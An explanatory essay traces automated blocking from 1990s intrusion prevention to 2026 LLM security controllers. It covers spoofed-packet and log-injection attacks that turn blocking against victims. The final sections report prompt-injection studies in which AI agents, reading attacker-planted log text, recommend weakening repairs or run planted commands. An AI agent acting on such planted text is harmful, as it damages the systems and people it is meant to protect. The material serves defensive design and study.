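# Automated blocking in network security as a precedent for AI systems that cut off access

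## How automatic blocking works, and what a language model changes

An intrusion prevention system (IPS) is software or a device that monitors network traffic or logs for attacks and blocks what it classifies as hostile. It grew out of the intrusion detection system (IDS), which raised an alarm and left the response to an administrator. By the late 1990s, most detection products on the market could also respond to their own alarms, by closing a connection or by making a router refuse traffic from some address. Automatic responses were attractive because they saved time. On a network of several hundred machines, an attacker who breaks into one at night may have hours to spread before anyone reads the alert.

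The drawback of automatic blocking is that a mistaken judgement takes a customer offline, whereas a false alarm only takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. When a defender's own blocking brings down a legitimate service, it is a self-inflicted denial of service. Network operators have faced this risk for as long as they have had automatic blocking.

Security companies now sell systems in which a large language model (LLM) helps decide whether to block accounts and whole machines as well as addresses. An LLM controller is an LLM with tools that let it order a cut-off. A cut-off is any action that removes access, such as blocking an address, disabling an account, isolating a machine or revoking a key.

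### From event to cut-off

These systems, old and new, follow the same few steps. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes them using four components from the Common Intrusion Detection Framework, a general model of detection systems. Event generators report what happens, such as a packet passing or a user logging in, whether or not it is suspicious. Analysis engines search these events for signs of an attack. Storage keeps the record so that people can examine it later, and countermeasures act on the analysis engines' conclusions.

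In 1998, detectors treated a request to a web server for a program called phf as a sign of attack. The event generator copies the request's packets from the network. The analysis engine searches their text for the letters "phf" and reports an attack if it finds them. The storage component logs the attack. A countermeasure can then close the connection or add the sender's address to a router's filter list. Most commercial products at the time had some countermeasure of this kind, and administrators could add a home-made response program to those that lacked one.

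An attacker can target all four components, for example by blinding the event generator, misleading the analysis or tampering with the stored record. The countermeasures matter most for automatic blocking, because an attacker can make them react to legitimate use. When that happens, Ptacek and Newsham warned, "the IDS can actually be turned against the network using it", often without anyone noticing. One method is spoofing, or sending packets with a false source address so that the block falls on somebody else. Twenty-eight years later, Enriquez (2026) described the same attack against AI-driven defences in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*. The attacker produces signals strong enough to cross the detection threshold, and the automated containment disables the company's own access.

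The experiments in the 1998 paper concern a different weakness, in the evidence. A monitor receives a copy of a packet and has to infer what the receiving machine did with the original. That machine may have run out of memory, or rejected the packet because of a bad checksum. In an insertion attack, the sender adds packets that the monitor accepts and the target discards. The web server receives a request for phf, while the monitor assembles a longer string that doesn't contain "phf" and so doesn't detect the request. Ptacek and Newsham tried insertion, evasion (sending packets that the target accepts and the monitor misses) and denial of service against four of the most popular detection systems, and all four were vulnerable to every attack. A cleverer analysis engine would not have helped much, because the missing facts were never in the telemetry (the logs, alerts and measurements on which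 a blocking decision rests). A language model that reads the same telemetry lacks those facts too.

### In the path or after the fact

Where the countermeasure sits decides what it can stop. *Active Response* (2004), a chapter in a handbook on the open-source detector Snort that counts Michael Rash among its coauthors, compares the options. An inline IPS stands in the path of the traffic. Every packet has to go through it, and it can discard or rewrite a hostile one as it passes. Active response works from the side: after an alert, it changes a firewall rule, an account or a connection so that whatever comes next cannot get in. (The chapter sometimes stretches "active response" to cover both. The narrower sense is more useful, since the timing is what differs.)

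The Slammer worm of 2003 fitted its entire attack into one 404-byte packet, which exploited a hole in Microsoft's SQL Server. By the time an alert led to a new firewall rule, the packet had already infected the server, so only a device in the traffic's path could block it in time.

Snortsam, a free program of the period, is active response in its simplest form. A modified copy of Snort sends a command over an encrypted connection to the firewall, where Snortsam blocks the offending address for a set time, from seconds to years. One of the chapter's demonstration attacks requests the password file of a web forum. Snortsam can only block the sender after that first request, which it cannot prevent from succeeding.

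An inline device is more powerful than Snortsam but also more exposed to attack. Snortsam's detector can monitor traffic from behind a network tap, where attackers can hardly reach it. An inline device is easier to attack, and anyone who takes it over controls the traffic. The chapter calls inline prevention "the most potent and potentially hazardous subset" of automatic response. It also advises caution about any tool without a protected list, which names the addresses, accounts or services that the system may never block.

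LLM controllers are a form of active response, because they act too slowly to hold traffic while they decide. Among the vendors discussed below, the fastest reported containment took 21 seconds, and no network can hold a packet that long. The first move of an attack will usually have succeeded before the model has processed any data.

### Wrong, or out of order

A false positive is a legitimate event that the system classifies as hostile, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. *Active Response* describes false positives as unavoidable even with a well-tuned detector, because legitimate traffic can share the features that mark an attack. A false positive is a nuisance if the system only raises alarms, but if the alarm triggers a firewall, every false positive cuts somebody off.

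The system can also fail, and its design determines what happens to traffic when it does. A fail-open firewall lets everything through, while a fail-closed one blocks everything, which protects the network but makes it unreachable. Ptacek and Newsham held that good firewalls fail closed. They pointed out that a passive detector cannot do this because traffic does not pass through it, so traffic continues unmonitored when the detector fails.

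Active response fails partly open and partly closed. If the analysis engine goes down, the system issues no new blocks, but those already in the firewall stay until a timer or a person lifts them. Likewise, if an LLM controller's model went offline, new attackers would not be blocked, while anyone it had already blocked would stay locked out.

### One failed login, two controllers

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes two traditional layers of analysis in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems. Log-analysis tools first flag activity, relying mainly on correlation rules, thresholds and signatures. Junior analysts then triage the alerts, weighing each against other information, such as intelligence about current threats and the importance of the machine concerned. If they confirm an attack,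 response software runs a playbook, a fixed sequence of actions set in advance.

Suppose a company's mail service records a failed login to a payroll clerk's account at 02:14. The password was wrong, and this was the fifth failed login in ten minutes from the same unfamiliar address.

A fixed rule might block an address for an hour after five failed logins from it within ten minutes. The rule uses only the source address, outcome and time of each attempt, and it decides by counting failures. Its only possible action is a timed firewall entry of the kind that Snortsam writes. A clerk who has forgotten a new password while travelling gets the same block as a thief, and a thief who stops after four tries gets none. These results are crude, but an engineer can predict them by reading the rule, and the same five events will produce the same block each time.

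An LLM controller receives the alert as text and, depending on its tools, may look up the clerk's usual devices and hours, recent changes to the mailbox, open support tickets and the company's written procedures. Suppose it finds a successful login to the same account two minutes later from a second address, followed by a new mailbox rule that forwards invoices to an outside recipient. It concludes that someone has taken over the account and orders a suspension, a password reset and an end to all open sessions. By then the fixed rule has blocked the first address, which no longer matters, and the rule has no field linking the second address to the first. If the controller instead finds a support ticket in which the clerk, on a business trip, complains of being unable to log in, it may do nothing or pass the case to an analyst.

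The model does the reading that the junior analyst used to do, and if it has the tools, it can then carry out the playbook itself. It gets both of the clerk's cases right where the rule got them wrong. But nobody can list its decisions in advance by reading a line of configuration, and a small change in the wording or order of the evidence may change its decision in a close case. Some of what it reads also comes from outsiders. The username field of a failed login holds whatever the person typed, which may be a prompt injection, text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The only part that engineers still fix beforehand is the set of actions the model can order, so a controller with no tool for disabling accounts cannot disable one.

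### Who decides in the products of 2026

Blackpoint Cyber (2026), a company that monitors the customers of IT service firms, announced on 8 July an "AI SOC Agent" (SOC stands for security operations centre) for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The company says the agent takes under two minutes on average, and 21 seconds at best, to contain an attack that uses stolen credentials. Blackpoint's *The Clock Is Ticking*, published the same day, describes how the agent works. A machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. If a case then passes a confidence threshold for a known pattern, such as a suspicious login or mailbox rule, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning. Cases below the threshold go to a human analyst with the agent's reasoning.

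Before that, the agent spent months only making recommendations. In *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026), Blackpoint's chief executive, Gagan Singh, says analysts compared each of the agent's conclusions with what they would have done themselves. This trial period resembles what network engineers call simulation mode, in which a system records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing.

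Blackpoint does not name the model it uses, but its release refers to "the same large language models empowering defenders", and an agent that investigates a case and writes out its reasoning is hard to build without one. Most likely, a conventional classifier selects the cases, an LLM investigates them, and a numerical threshold determines whether the LLM may act alone. The vendor's numbers warrant some caution because one of its two announcements describes training on hundreds of breaches and nearly a million accounts, while the other describes thousands of breaches and millions of accounts. Neither gives an error rate.

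Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security suite, covers more ground. According to the documentation from Microsoft, it combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, works out which assets the attacker controls, and then takes one or more of these actions:

- It contains a device, so that communication with that device stops, or contains the address of a device that Defender does not manage.
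- It isolates a compromised device from nearly everything except the security services, for a limited time. The documentation still marked this as a preview in mid-2026.
- It disables a user's account in the company's directory.
- It contains a user, which leaves the account alive but blocks its use on protected machines.

Attack disruption acts without waiting for a person's approval, even on the "semi" setting, and Microsoft's configuration guide recommends full automation. Administrators can exempt particular users, devices and addresses, although Microsoft advises against it. The 2004 handbook took the opposite view, treating the protected list as the first thing to look for.

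A timestamped case that Microsoft published from the company QNET shows the steps. After a user opened a malicious file, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, at 09:23:20. With no analyst involved, the system decided to isolate the machine at 09:25:02, started the playbook at 09:25:16, and had the machine off the network at 09:25:28. Correlating the alerts and choosing a response took 102 of the 128 seconds. This was also active response in the old sense, because the malicious code was already running when the first alert came.

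Microsoft says it takes such actions only at 99% confidence or higher. It defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. At exactly 99%, one in a hundred actions would hit something legitimate. The figure comes from Microsoft itself, which uses both machine-learning outputs and expert classification of incidents to sort true detections from false ones. Detectors run in an audit mode, a form of simulation, before broad release, and security teams can undo every action.

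Older kinds of model make most of the decisions. Microsoft lists graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models, all built for the purpose, and does not attribute any particular cut-off to the language models. It describes nothing like a general LLM that reads a case and picks a tool. Microsoft says that a related feature, predictive shielding, responds to an active attack by restricting accounts and machines that the attacker has not reached yet but probably will. It can therefore cut off people who have done nothing suspicious.

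Microsoft already let its classifiers isolate a machine without human approval, but it withheld that action from its general-purpose agents when their preview opened in August 2026. On its *Project Perception* page, Microsoft describes cooperating AI agents with "actuators" that turn decisions into effects, and promises that a human will approve every high-impact action. The preview left out autonomous remediation altogether. Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, reported that reversible actions such as isolating a machine would follow later in the year, while riskier ones such as patching would still need human approval. Montenegro agreed with this caution, arguing that it is easier to propose a fix than to earn the trust to carry it out.

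The gap has since been narrowing. In October Microsoft added Guardian Agents, which watch a company's other AI agents and can "recommend or apply containment measures" against them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray*). People still make the consequential decisions, and the models operate within fixed controls. In November four of Perception's investigating agents and a reconnaissance agent came out of preview (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*).

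Blackpoint's agent is the clearest case of a language model close to the decision to block, and even there a classifier and a threshold come before it. If the trend holds, models will make more of these decisions, and operators will want to know which lessons from firewalls still apply. Some of those lessons come from letting any machine act before a person has looked. Others may come only from rules that count events and from packets whose sender can be forged.

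## Forged source addresses

The sender of a packet fills in its source address. Routers need only the destination address to deliver the packet, and most never check the source address. Anyone who can write raw packets can therefore put someone else's address on them, and so choose whom an automatic blocking system cuts off.

Suppose a company's firewall blocks any address that sends a packet matching a known attack. The attack on it takes four steps:

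1. The attacker picks an address that the company depends on, such as the DNS server that translates website names into addresses.
2. The attacker sends the company a packet that matches the attack signature, with the DNS server's address in the source field.
3. The detector recognises the attack and passes the source address to the firewall.
4. The firewall drops everything from that address, including the DNS server's answers to the company's own staff, who can no longer open websites by name.

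Any reply to the forged packet goes to the DNS server. The attacker never sees it and doesn't need to.

*Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 1998) was published as RFC 2267, part of the series in which internet engineers publish their standards and advice, and was replaced by RFC 2827 in 2000. It describes a human administrator who responds to an attack by filtering its apparent source. If the source is forged, the filter cuts off innocent people, and the administrator "unwittingly becomes an accomplice of the attacker". An automatic system can make the same mistake, and it adds the filter before anyone has looked at the address, when a person might have noticed that it belongs to a business partner.

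*A Rookie's Guide to Defensive Blocks*, in the trade magazine Network Computing, soon gave a larger example. An attacker forges several thousand UDP packets from the addresses of AOL, then a major American internet provider, until the target has blocked all of AOL's users. This would work only if each packet triggered a block on a whole range of addresses. If each block covered 256 addresses, 4,000 packets would shut out about a million. Other attackers might forge only selected addresses. When a member of the Firewall Wizards mailing list proposed half-hour bans for obvious scans, DuFresne (2002), in *RE: Intrusion Prevention Firewall*, asked what would happen if the scans bore the addresses of the company's partners, or of sites its users needed.

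### Evidence that needs a reply

The reliability of a source address depends on the protocol. UDP has no handshake, so a single packet can carry a complete request, and nothing in it shows that the sender can receive replies at the address it gave.

TCP, which carries most web and email traffic, opens with a handshake in which the client sends a packet called a SYN. The server sends a random 32-bit number to the SYN's source address and accepts no data until the client acknowledges that number. A forger who cannot see the reply has to guess among 2³² (about 4.3 billion) values. If the server waits a minute and the forger sends a thousand guesses a second, the 60,000 guesses have about one chance in 72,000 of succeeding. The forger's odds are usually worse, because the real owner of the address receives a reply to a connection it never opened and answers with a reset, which ends the attempt.

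An attacker can get around this protection by reading the number in traffic on its way to the real address or, on some older systems, by predicting it. The protection also doesn't cover the opening SYN, which is as easy to forge as any UDP packet, so the source address of a "port scan" that consists only of SYNs doesn't show who sent it.

Michael Rash, later a coauthor of *Active Response*, turned this into a rule for automatic blocking in February 2000. Rash (2000), in *Automated IDS response*, was worried about the decoy option in the scanning program nmap, which hides a real scan among copies with forged addresses. A system that blocks every scanner will block the forged addresses too. Rash suggested blocking an address only for attacks that require two-way communication, such as an exploit against a script on a web server. The exploit travels inside a TCP connection, so the sender must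 have received the server's sequence number. Warfield (2000), in *Re: Automated IDS response*, gave similar advice about PortSentry, a free Unix tool that blocks port scanners. PortSentry worked well on scans that completed a TCP connection, but Warfield advised against letting it react to UDP or "stealth" scans, which never complete a TCP connection.

A drawback of the rule is that it never blocks the sender of a one-packet attack like Slammer, but an inline device can still discard the hostile packet itself. Discarding a forged packet harms only the forger. Other people are harmed when the device also treats later packets from the same address as hostile, because those may come from the address's real owner.

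### BlackICE Defender

The day after Rash's message, Kopf (2000), in *RE: Automated IDS response*, wrote that BlackICE Defender, a personal firewall from Network ICE, already followed this rule and blocked traffic only for attacks that were "non-spoofable". In the same discussion, Network ICE's chief technology officer, Robert Graham, gave the example of a typical cable-modem user, who received about 20 genuine scans a day. He said these were not worth a change to the firewall. The product started blocking when it saw the user's own machine answer a request meant for Back Orifice, a program that intruders used to control Windows computers remotely.

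A reply to a Back Orifice request is a good sign that the machine is infected, but poor evidence of who sent the request. Back Orifice ran over UDP, so an infected machine would reply to a forged source address as readily as to a real one, and a monitor would see traffic in both directions in either case. Rash's rule works only if it is read strictly, as requiring the sender to use something it could have learned only from the reply.

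In October 2002, a system administrator at China Netcom published a test in which BlackICE did not follow even the loose version (Gong 2002, *Multiple Vendor PC firewall remote denial of services Vulnerability*). Gong installed a clean copy of BlackICE with default settings on a Windows 2000 server. From a Linux machine, Gong sent it five UDP packets containing only the word "PONG", with a DNS server's address forged as the source. The packets imitated the internal messages of trinoo, a tool for flooding attacks. The BlackICE icon flashed, a new entry appeared in its firewall settings, and the DNS server immediately became unreachable. Gong repeated the attack with Google's address and with that of Network ICE's own website. The sending program received no reply in any of the three runs.

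The flaw was in the choice of which alerts could trigger a block, because an attacker needs only one that a forged packet can set off. A trinoo message is serious if it is genuine, and BlackICE seems to have blocked according to how dangerous an attack looked, without considering whether its source address could be forged. Kopf's description may have been wrong from the start, or Network ICE may have later added signatures without checking them for this.

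Norton Personal Firewall had the same weakness, and two packets were enough to exploit it. BlackICE's support staff told Gong that in the current product "there is nothing that can be done to correct this". Symantec (2002), replying to Gong's advisory, rated the risk in Norton as low because a block expired after 30 minutes by default and users could put an address on an exclusion list (an early protected list). But the attacker can renew the block by sending two more packets every half hour, and a user who suddenly can't reach a website has to work out that the firewall on their own computer is blocking it.

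The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the BlackICE flaw as CVE-2003-1527, and MITRE's *CVE 2002 2336* covers the Norton flaw. Aqua Security's *CVE-2003-1527* (2003) rates the BlackICE flaw medium severity, 4.3 out of 10, and limits it to products "configured to automatically block attacks". That was the default setting in Gong's test.

### The Tor relays

A forged packet can also get someone cut off by a company that never received the packet. The Tor network hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays that volunteers run, often on rented servers. In October 2024, someone began sending machines around the internet SYN packets that listed Tor relays' addresses as the source.

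*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a statement from the Tor Project, reports that from 20 October, abuse complaints about port scanning reached Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays. Complaints about ordinary relays went to hosting companies such as Hetzner and OVH, many of them sent automatically. Some hosts suspended relay operators' accounts or blocked the directory authorities' addresses. A few relays went offline temporarily, but Tor's users were unaffected. Investigators found the source of the forged packets and got it shut down on 7 November, but some operators still saw forged packets after that.

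The hosting companies had no traffic of their own to judge by, only complaints based on logs that took the sender's address from the source field of a SYN packet. Proulx, in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, mentioned a complaint whose only evidence was three SYN packets. Such evidence would not have met Rash's standard, because a SYN is sent before any reply.

*Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Corallo, 2024) quotes an appeal from Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator, who asked other network operators to ignore complaints from one particularly active company. According to Bourdon, the company complained about any address that appeared to send a SYN to port 22, the port for remote logins, without trying to filter out forgeries. It defended its reports by saying that it looked addresses up in VirusTotal, a database of malware reports, and found them infected. Such a lookup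 returns what other people have reported about an address, so it cannot show whether that address sent the packet. Enough forged scans could even give an address a bad record.

Corallo's reply describes a slower kind of damage, in which so many networks send automatic complaints on flimsy grounds that large hosting companies can't investigate them all. Corallo had started discarding every complaint from networks that didn't answer questions, presumably including the occasional true one.

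### Censors that skip the handshake

Rash's rule also depends on the monitor correctly detecting whether a handshake took place. The censorship systems of China, Iran and Kazakhstan don't check this properly, and Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) exploited that flaw in *Your Censor is My Censor*. After someone requests a forbidden website, these systems often block even harmless traffic between the two machines for another one to three minutes. An attacker who can forge a forbidden request from a victim's address can therefore cut the victim off from a chosen server.

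The forgery worked because none of the systems required a full TCP handshake, even though a web request comes after one. A forged SYN followed by a forged data packet with the forbidden request was enough, without any sign that the sender had received the server's sequence number. One Indian provider's system reacted to the data packet alone, although it did not keep blocking afterwards.

Bock and colleagues tried the attack on their own machines, sending forged packets from Seattle and repeating each test 20 times. In Iran it worked every time against every victim. In Kazakhstan it always worked with encrypted web requests. With unencrypted requests it failed for victims in some places, probably because the forged and genuine packets passed through different censorship equipment. In China the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the locations and the type of request.

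These tests gave the attacker one advantage. Iran and Kazakhstan block a specific connection, which includes a port number that the victim's computer picks, and the researchers let the attacker know that number. A real attacker would have to trigger a block for all 65,535 possible ports, at two packets each, and renew the blocks before they expired. In Iran, where a block lasts 180 seconds, that takes

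2 × 65,535 ÷ 180 ≈ 728 packets per second,

or about 422 kilobits per second, which an ordinary home connection can manage. Kazakhstan's shorter blocks would require 1,093 packets per second. In China, four packets every three minutes can sustain one kind of block indefinitely, because it covers all the victim's ports, but only an attacker inside the country can trigger that kind. The victim may also make things worse. In Iran and Kazakhstan every matching packet restarts the timer, so someone who keeps trying to reconnect prolongs the block.

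Checking for a full handshake would stop the attack, but Bock and colleagues think a national censor would find that difficult. Traffic leaving a country often takes a different route from traffic entering it, so the server's reply may never pass through the device that handles the client's packets. A company whose traffic all goes through one firewall doesn't have this problem and can apply Rash's rule. It should still test that its equipment does so, because in related work Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers can also make ordinary firewalls and intrusion prevention systems flood a victim with traffic.

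### Filtering forged packets at their source

Ferguson and Senie wanted to stop forged packets where they start. An internet provider knows which addresses it has assigned to a customer, so the router on the customer's line can forward packets from those addresses and drop all others. This method, called source-address validation, still lets the customer forge a neighbour's address within the permitted range, but not Google's. Networks have a weak incentive to adopt it, because filtering outgoing packets mainly protects other networks.

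Twenty-eight years later, coverage is still poor, though its exact extent is unknown. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured outgoing traffic from 2,648 networks in January 2026 and detected no validation in 85.8% of them. That figure is probably too high, because one of the methods relies on misconfigured devices that forward packets with somebody else's address, and it can detect missing filters but not working ones. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues used a program that volunteers install, and found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let forged packets out. The volunteers are not a random sample either, and most of the tests come from behind address translation, which can itself stop forged packets, according to *State of IP Spoofing*, a page from CAIDA, the research group that runs the program.

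A network that passes such a test may still have gaps. *Martians Among Us* (Anghel, Lone and colleagues, 2025) searched seven years of route measurements for source addresses that should never appear on the public internet, such as the private ones that home routers hand out. More than 13,000 networks had let such packets through. Of those with a recent result from the volunteers' program, about 63% had passed its test as unable to send forged packets.

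Repairs can take years. CAIDA publishes monthly lists of networks from which it has received forged packets. One network, ACS-INTERNET, first sent them in September 2016 and was still sending them according to CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025). The *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) dates the fix to 12 March 2026, nine and a half years after the first forged packet.

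The exact percentage hardly matters to an attacker, because one unfiltered network is enough to forge almost any address in the world. Defenders can solve part of the problem themselves by dropping packets that arrive from outside but carry the network's own internal addresses, but Wang and colleagues found no such check in 66.6% of the IPv4 networks they measured. The check protects a company's own servers from this kind of block but not the outside addresses the company relies on, so an operator still has to treat the source of any one-way packet as unproven.

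### What an outsider can forge in a model's evidence

An LLM controller acts on accounts, agents and keys as well as addresses. As with the handshake, a designer can test each kind of identifier by asking what a person must have received, or must possess, to make it appear in the log.

| Identifier | What an outsider needs to produce it | What ties it to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Sender name on an email | Nothing, since it is free text | A valid signature from the sending domain, which proves the domain but not the person |
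| User name in a failed login | The name, often just an email address | A successful login, preferably with a second factor |
| Agent identity in a message | Nothing, if agents state their own names | A certificate or signed token that the platform has checked |
| API key | A copy of the secret key | A request that the service accepted with that key |

The payroll clerk's failed logins at 02:14 include a source address and a user name. The address is hard to forge because the attempts ran over TCP, but anyone can type the user name. If the controller blocks the address after five failures, the block affects whoever made the attempts, or at least the connection they used. If it suspends the account instead, any outsider can lock the clerk out by entering five wrong passwords.

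API keys are a harder case, because a thief using a copied key produces the same log entries as the owner. Revoking a stolen key is still right, even though the owner temporarily loses service. A complaint that only names the key's owner is weaker grounds for revoking it, because anyone can write one without having the key.

Much of what an LLM controller reads is second-hand in this way, such as support tickets, threat feeds, and reports from other agents. Bock and colleagues describe a 2014 case that involved no forged packets. The developers of VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship, noticed that China's national firewall was copying their public list of servers and blocking all the addresses on it without checking them. They added innocent addresses to the list, and for two days they could choose which addresses the firewall blocked, until it began to verify them.

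A forged record can be identical to a genuine one, so a more capable model will not solve this by reading more carefully. Looking the identifier up elsewhere may only repeat the VirusTotal mistake. The fix belongs in the tools around the model. The logging system can mark which identifiers it has verified, and the tool that carries out a cut-off can reject any others. For example, a suspension tool might require the number of an authenticated session and reject a user name alone. This applies Rash's rule to accounts instead of addresses, and it has the same kind of drawback. The controller could no longer suspend an account based only on a convincing report and would have to pass the case to a person.

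## Forged text in logs and alerts

A completed handshake shows where a connection came from, but this only helps a system that takes the address from the connection. Many blocking tools take it from a log, where the real address may appear on the same line as text the visitor typed. In June 2007 Daniel Cid, who wrote the open-source log monitor OSSEC, published attacks on three such tools: DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts. All three protected servers against password guessing by counting failed logins from each address and blocking addresses with too many.

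### Two addresses in one line

After a failed login, the remote-login service SSH logs the user name and the source address. The address comes from the connection, but *Log injection* (Cid, 2007) showed that the user name can contain spaces, the word "from" and a second address. A blocking tool finds the address with a regular expression, a search pattern that describes the surrounding text. If the pattern is loose enough to match inside the user name, the tool blocks the address that the attacker typed there. Rash's handshake rule does not prevent this, because the attacker's connection is genuine.

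That version of the attack was already known. NVD's *CVE-2006-6301 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it in DenyHosts 2.5. The security company Tenable describes the same flaw in Fail2ban 0.7.4 and earlier (CVE-2006-6302). Skyttä (2006) reported the DenyHosts flaw to Red Hat's bug tracker in *CVE-2006-6301* on 7 December 2006, and the ticket closed within ten hours. Fail2ban's developers fixed their tool too.

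Those patches dealt with the user name, so Cid used a different message, one that did not require a login attempt. When a program connects to SSH and sends something other than a valid greeting, SSH logs an error that quotes what it received. Cid sent text that imitated the message SSH logs when a user's group may not log in. DenyHosts 2.6 searched for that message anywhere in a line, so it matched the quoted text. After five repeats, the default limit, it blocked the address that Cid had put in the text.

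DenyHosts also didn't check that the text it extracted was an address. It copied the text into the server's deny file, where "all" means every address. By inserting "all", an attacker could therefore block the whole internet from the server's SSH service, including remote administrators. According to Cid's announcement, the attack also bypassed allowlists.

BlockHosts 2.0.3 and Fail2ban 0.8 had similarly loose patterns, and their developers released patches. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published, but Cid supplied one that added a single character to the pattern, so that it matched a message only at the end of a line. SSH writes the real source address after the quoted text, so a forged message inside that text is never at the end of the line.

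### The argument over reading logs at all

In *Re: Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, sent the next day, Tavis Ormandy (2007) called the software "simply fundamentally flawed" and thought better patterns would not fix it. Ormandy recalled warning its developers a year earlier that more holes were certain to exist. Even a local user without special rights can usually write arbitrary log entries, which can be made to match any pattern. Ormandy preferred to ignore password guessing and make users choose strong passwords, which never bans a legitimate user. For anyone who insisted on automatic blocking, Ormandy recommended at least reading btmp, the system's structured record of failed logins, which stores the address in a separate field and so requires no pattern matching to find it.

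Cid agreed that automated response was dangerous, but said the problem applied to all intrusion detection because it has to rely on data that attackers supply. Cid's practical objection to btmp was that a central server can't collect and read it like ordinary logs.

Ormandy's prediction came true in 2013, when Fail2ban turned out to have the same kind of hole in a pattern for the Apache web server (CVE-2013-2178). Apache's error log includes the path that a visitor requested, and the pattern could match text inside that path. Fail2ban's *Developing Filters*, a guide to writing these patterns, now tells developers to anchor the address to text that the application wrote, try to inject an address into every new pattern, and keep the attempt as a permanent test.

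According to the guide, an application may write the same sentence in two situations, with an address in one and a user name in the other. If someone picks a user name that looks like an address, no pattern can tell the two lines apart, and the only remedy is to change the application.

Strict patterns closed the holes of 2006 and 2007, but each pattern closed only one hole in one log format. This worked because the tools needed only one piece of information from each log line, and a programmer could work out where in the line it would appear.

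### A reader without a pattern

An LLM controller reads the whole record, including any text an outsider has put there. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, browser identification, domain-name queries and attempted user names among the fields that attackers fill in themselves. In most prompt injection, the attacker has to place text on a page or in a document that the model will later open. An attacker can get text into a security log simply by sending a suspicious request, because the log exists to record such requests.

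Forged text can also do wider damage through an LLM controller. DenyHosts had one action, so a forger could choose only the target. Text that reaches an LLM controller can influence both the target and the action, within the limits of the controller's tools.

Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that current defences try to impose a division between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's conclusion that prompt injection, unlike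 SQL injection, may never be fully solved.

### False causes and harmful repairs

The most thorough test of forged telemetry concerns AIOps, the use of AI to run IT systems. An AIOps agent investigates faults and proposes or carries out repairs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, assumed an attacker who could use the target's public website and knew nothing about the agent behind it. Their attack has four stages:

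1. A crawler maps the pages and forms that accept input.
2. A second program sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can alter. Applications tend to log errors together with the input that caused them, so some of the text ends up in the telemetry.
3. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs and finds a ready-made explanation of the errors, along with a repair that would weaken the system.

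The planted text doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task. It offers a quick way to finish it.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service), with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In each attack, they tried to get the agent to install software from a malicious source, go back to a version with known holes, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and in about 90% of the 180 runs the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. Another model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand.

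The attack succeeded least often against the hotel service, at 82%, because the service recorded only the web addresses of requests, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the forged text. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than the older GPT-4o, but the attack still worked on it 84% of the time. Agents that fell for the attack sometimes strengthened it. One looked up the exact version of the company's web server and put it in the diagnosis, which made the false cause more convincing to anyone reviewing it.

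For comparison, the team tried ten standard prompt injections, which tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, in their easiest configuration. All ten failed. The agent recognised an attack in just over half of the runs and mostly ignored the text in the rest. So a model's resistance to crude commands is a poor guide to how it will treat a believable explanation.

None of the three repairs cut off access, and both models date from 2024 or 2025, so the 90% figure doesn't transfer directly to a controller that suspends accounts. But forged text would reach the controller's model by the same route. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI-driven security operations centres, but they left that question for future research.

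### Commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested more models, eight in all, on a simpler attack. Shah stored 32 hostile records and 10 harmless ones in a real cloud account as error logs, incident reports and build output. The hostile records contained a command, often presented as the official fix for the error. The models investigated each record five times, with tools for running commands. The test system intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

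The table shows the share of trials in which each model ran the planted command word for word, first under instructions that allowed it to fix problems and then under instructions only to report them. The last two columns count any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous when the model was allowed to fix problems.

| Model | Planted command, free to act | Planted command, told only to report | Any dangerous command, hostile records | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
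|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

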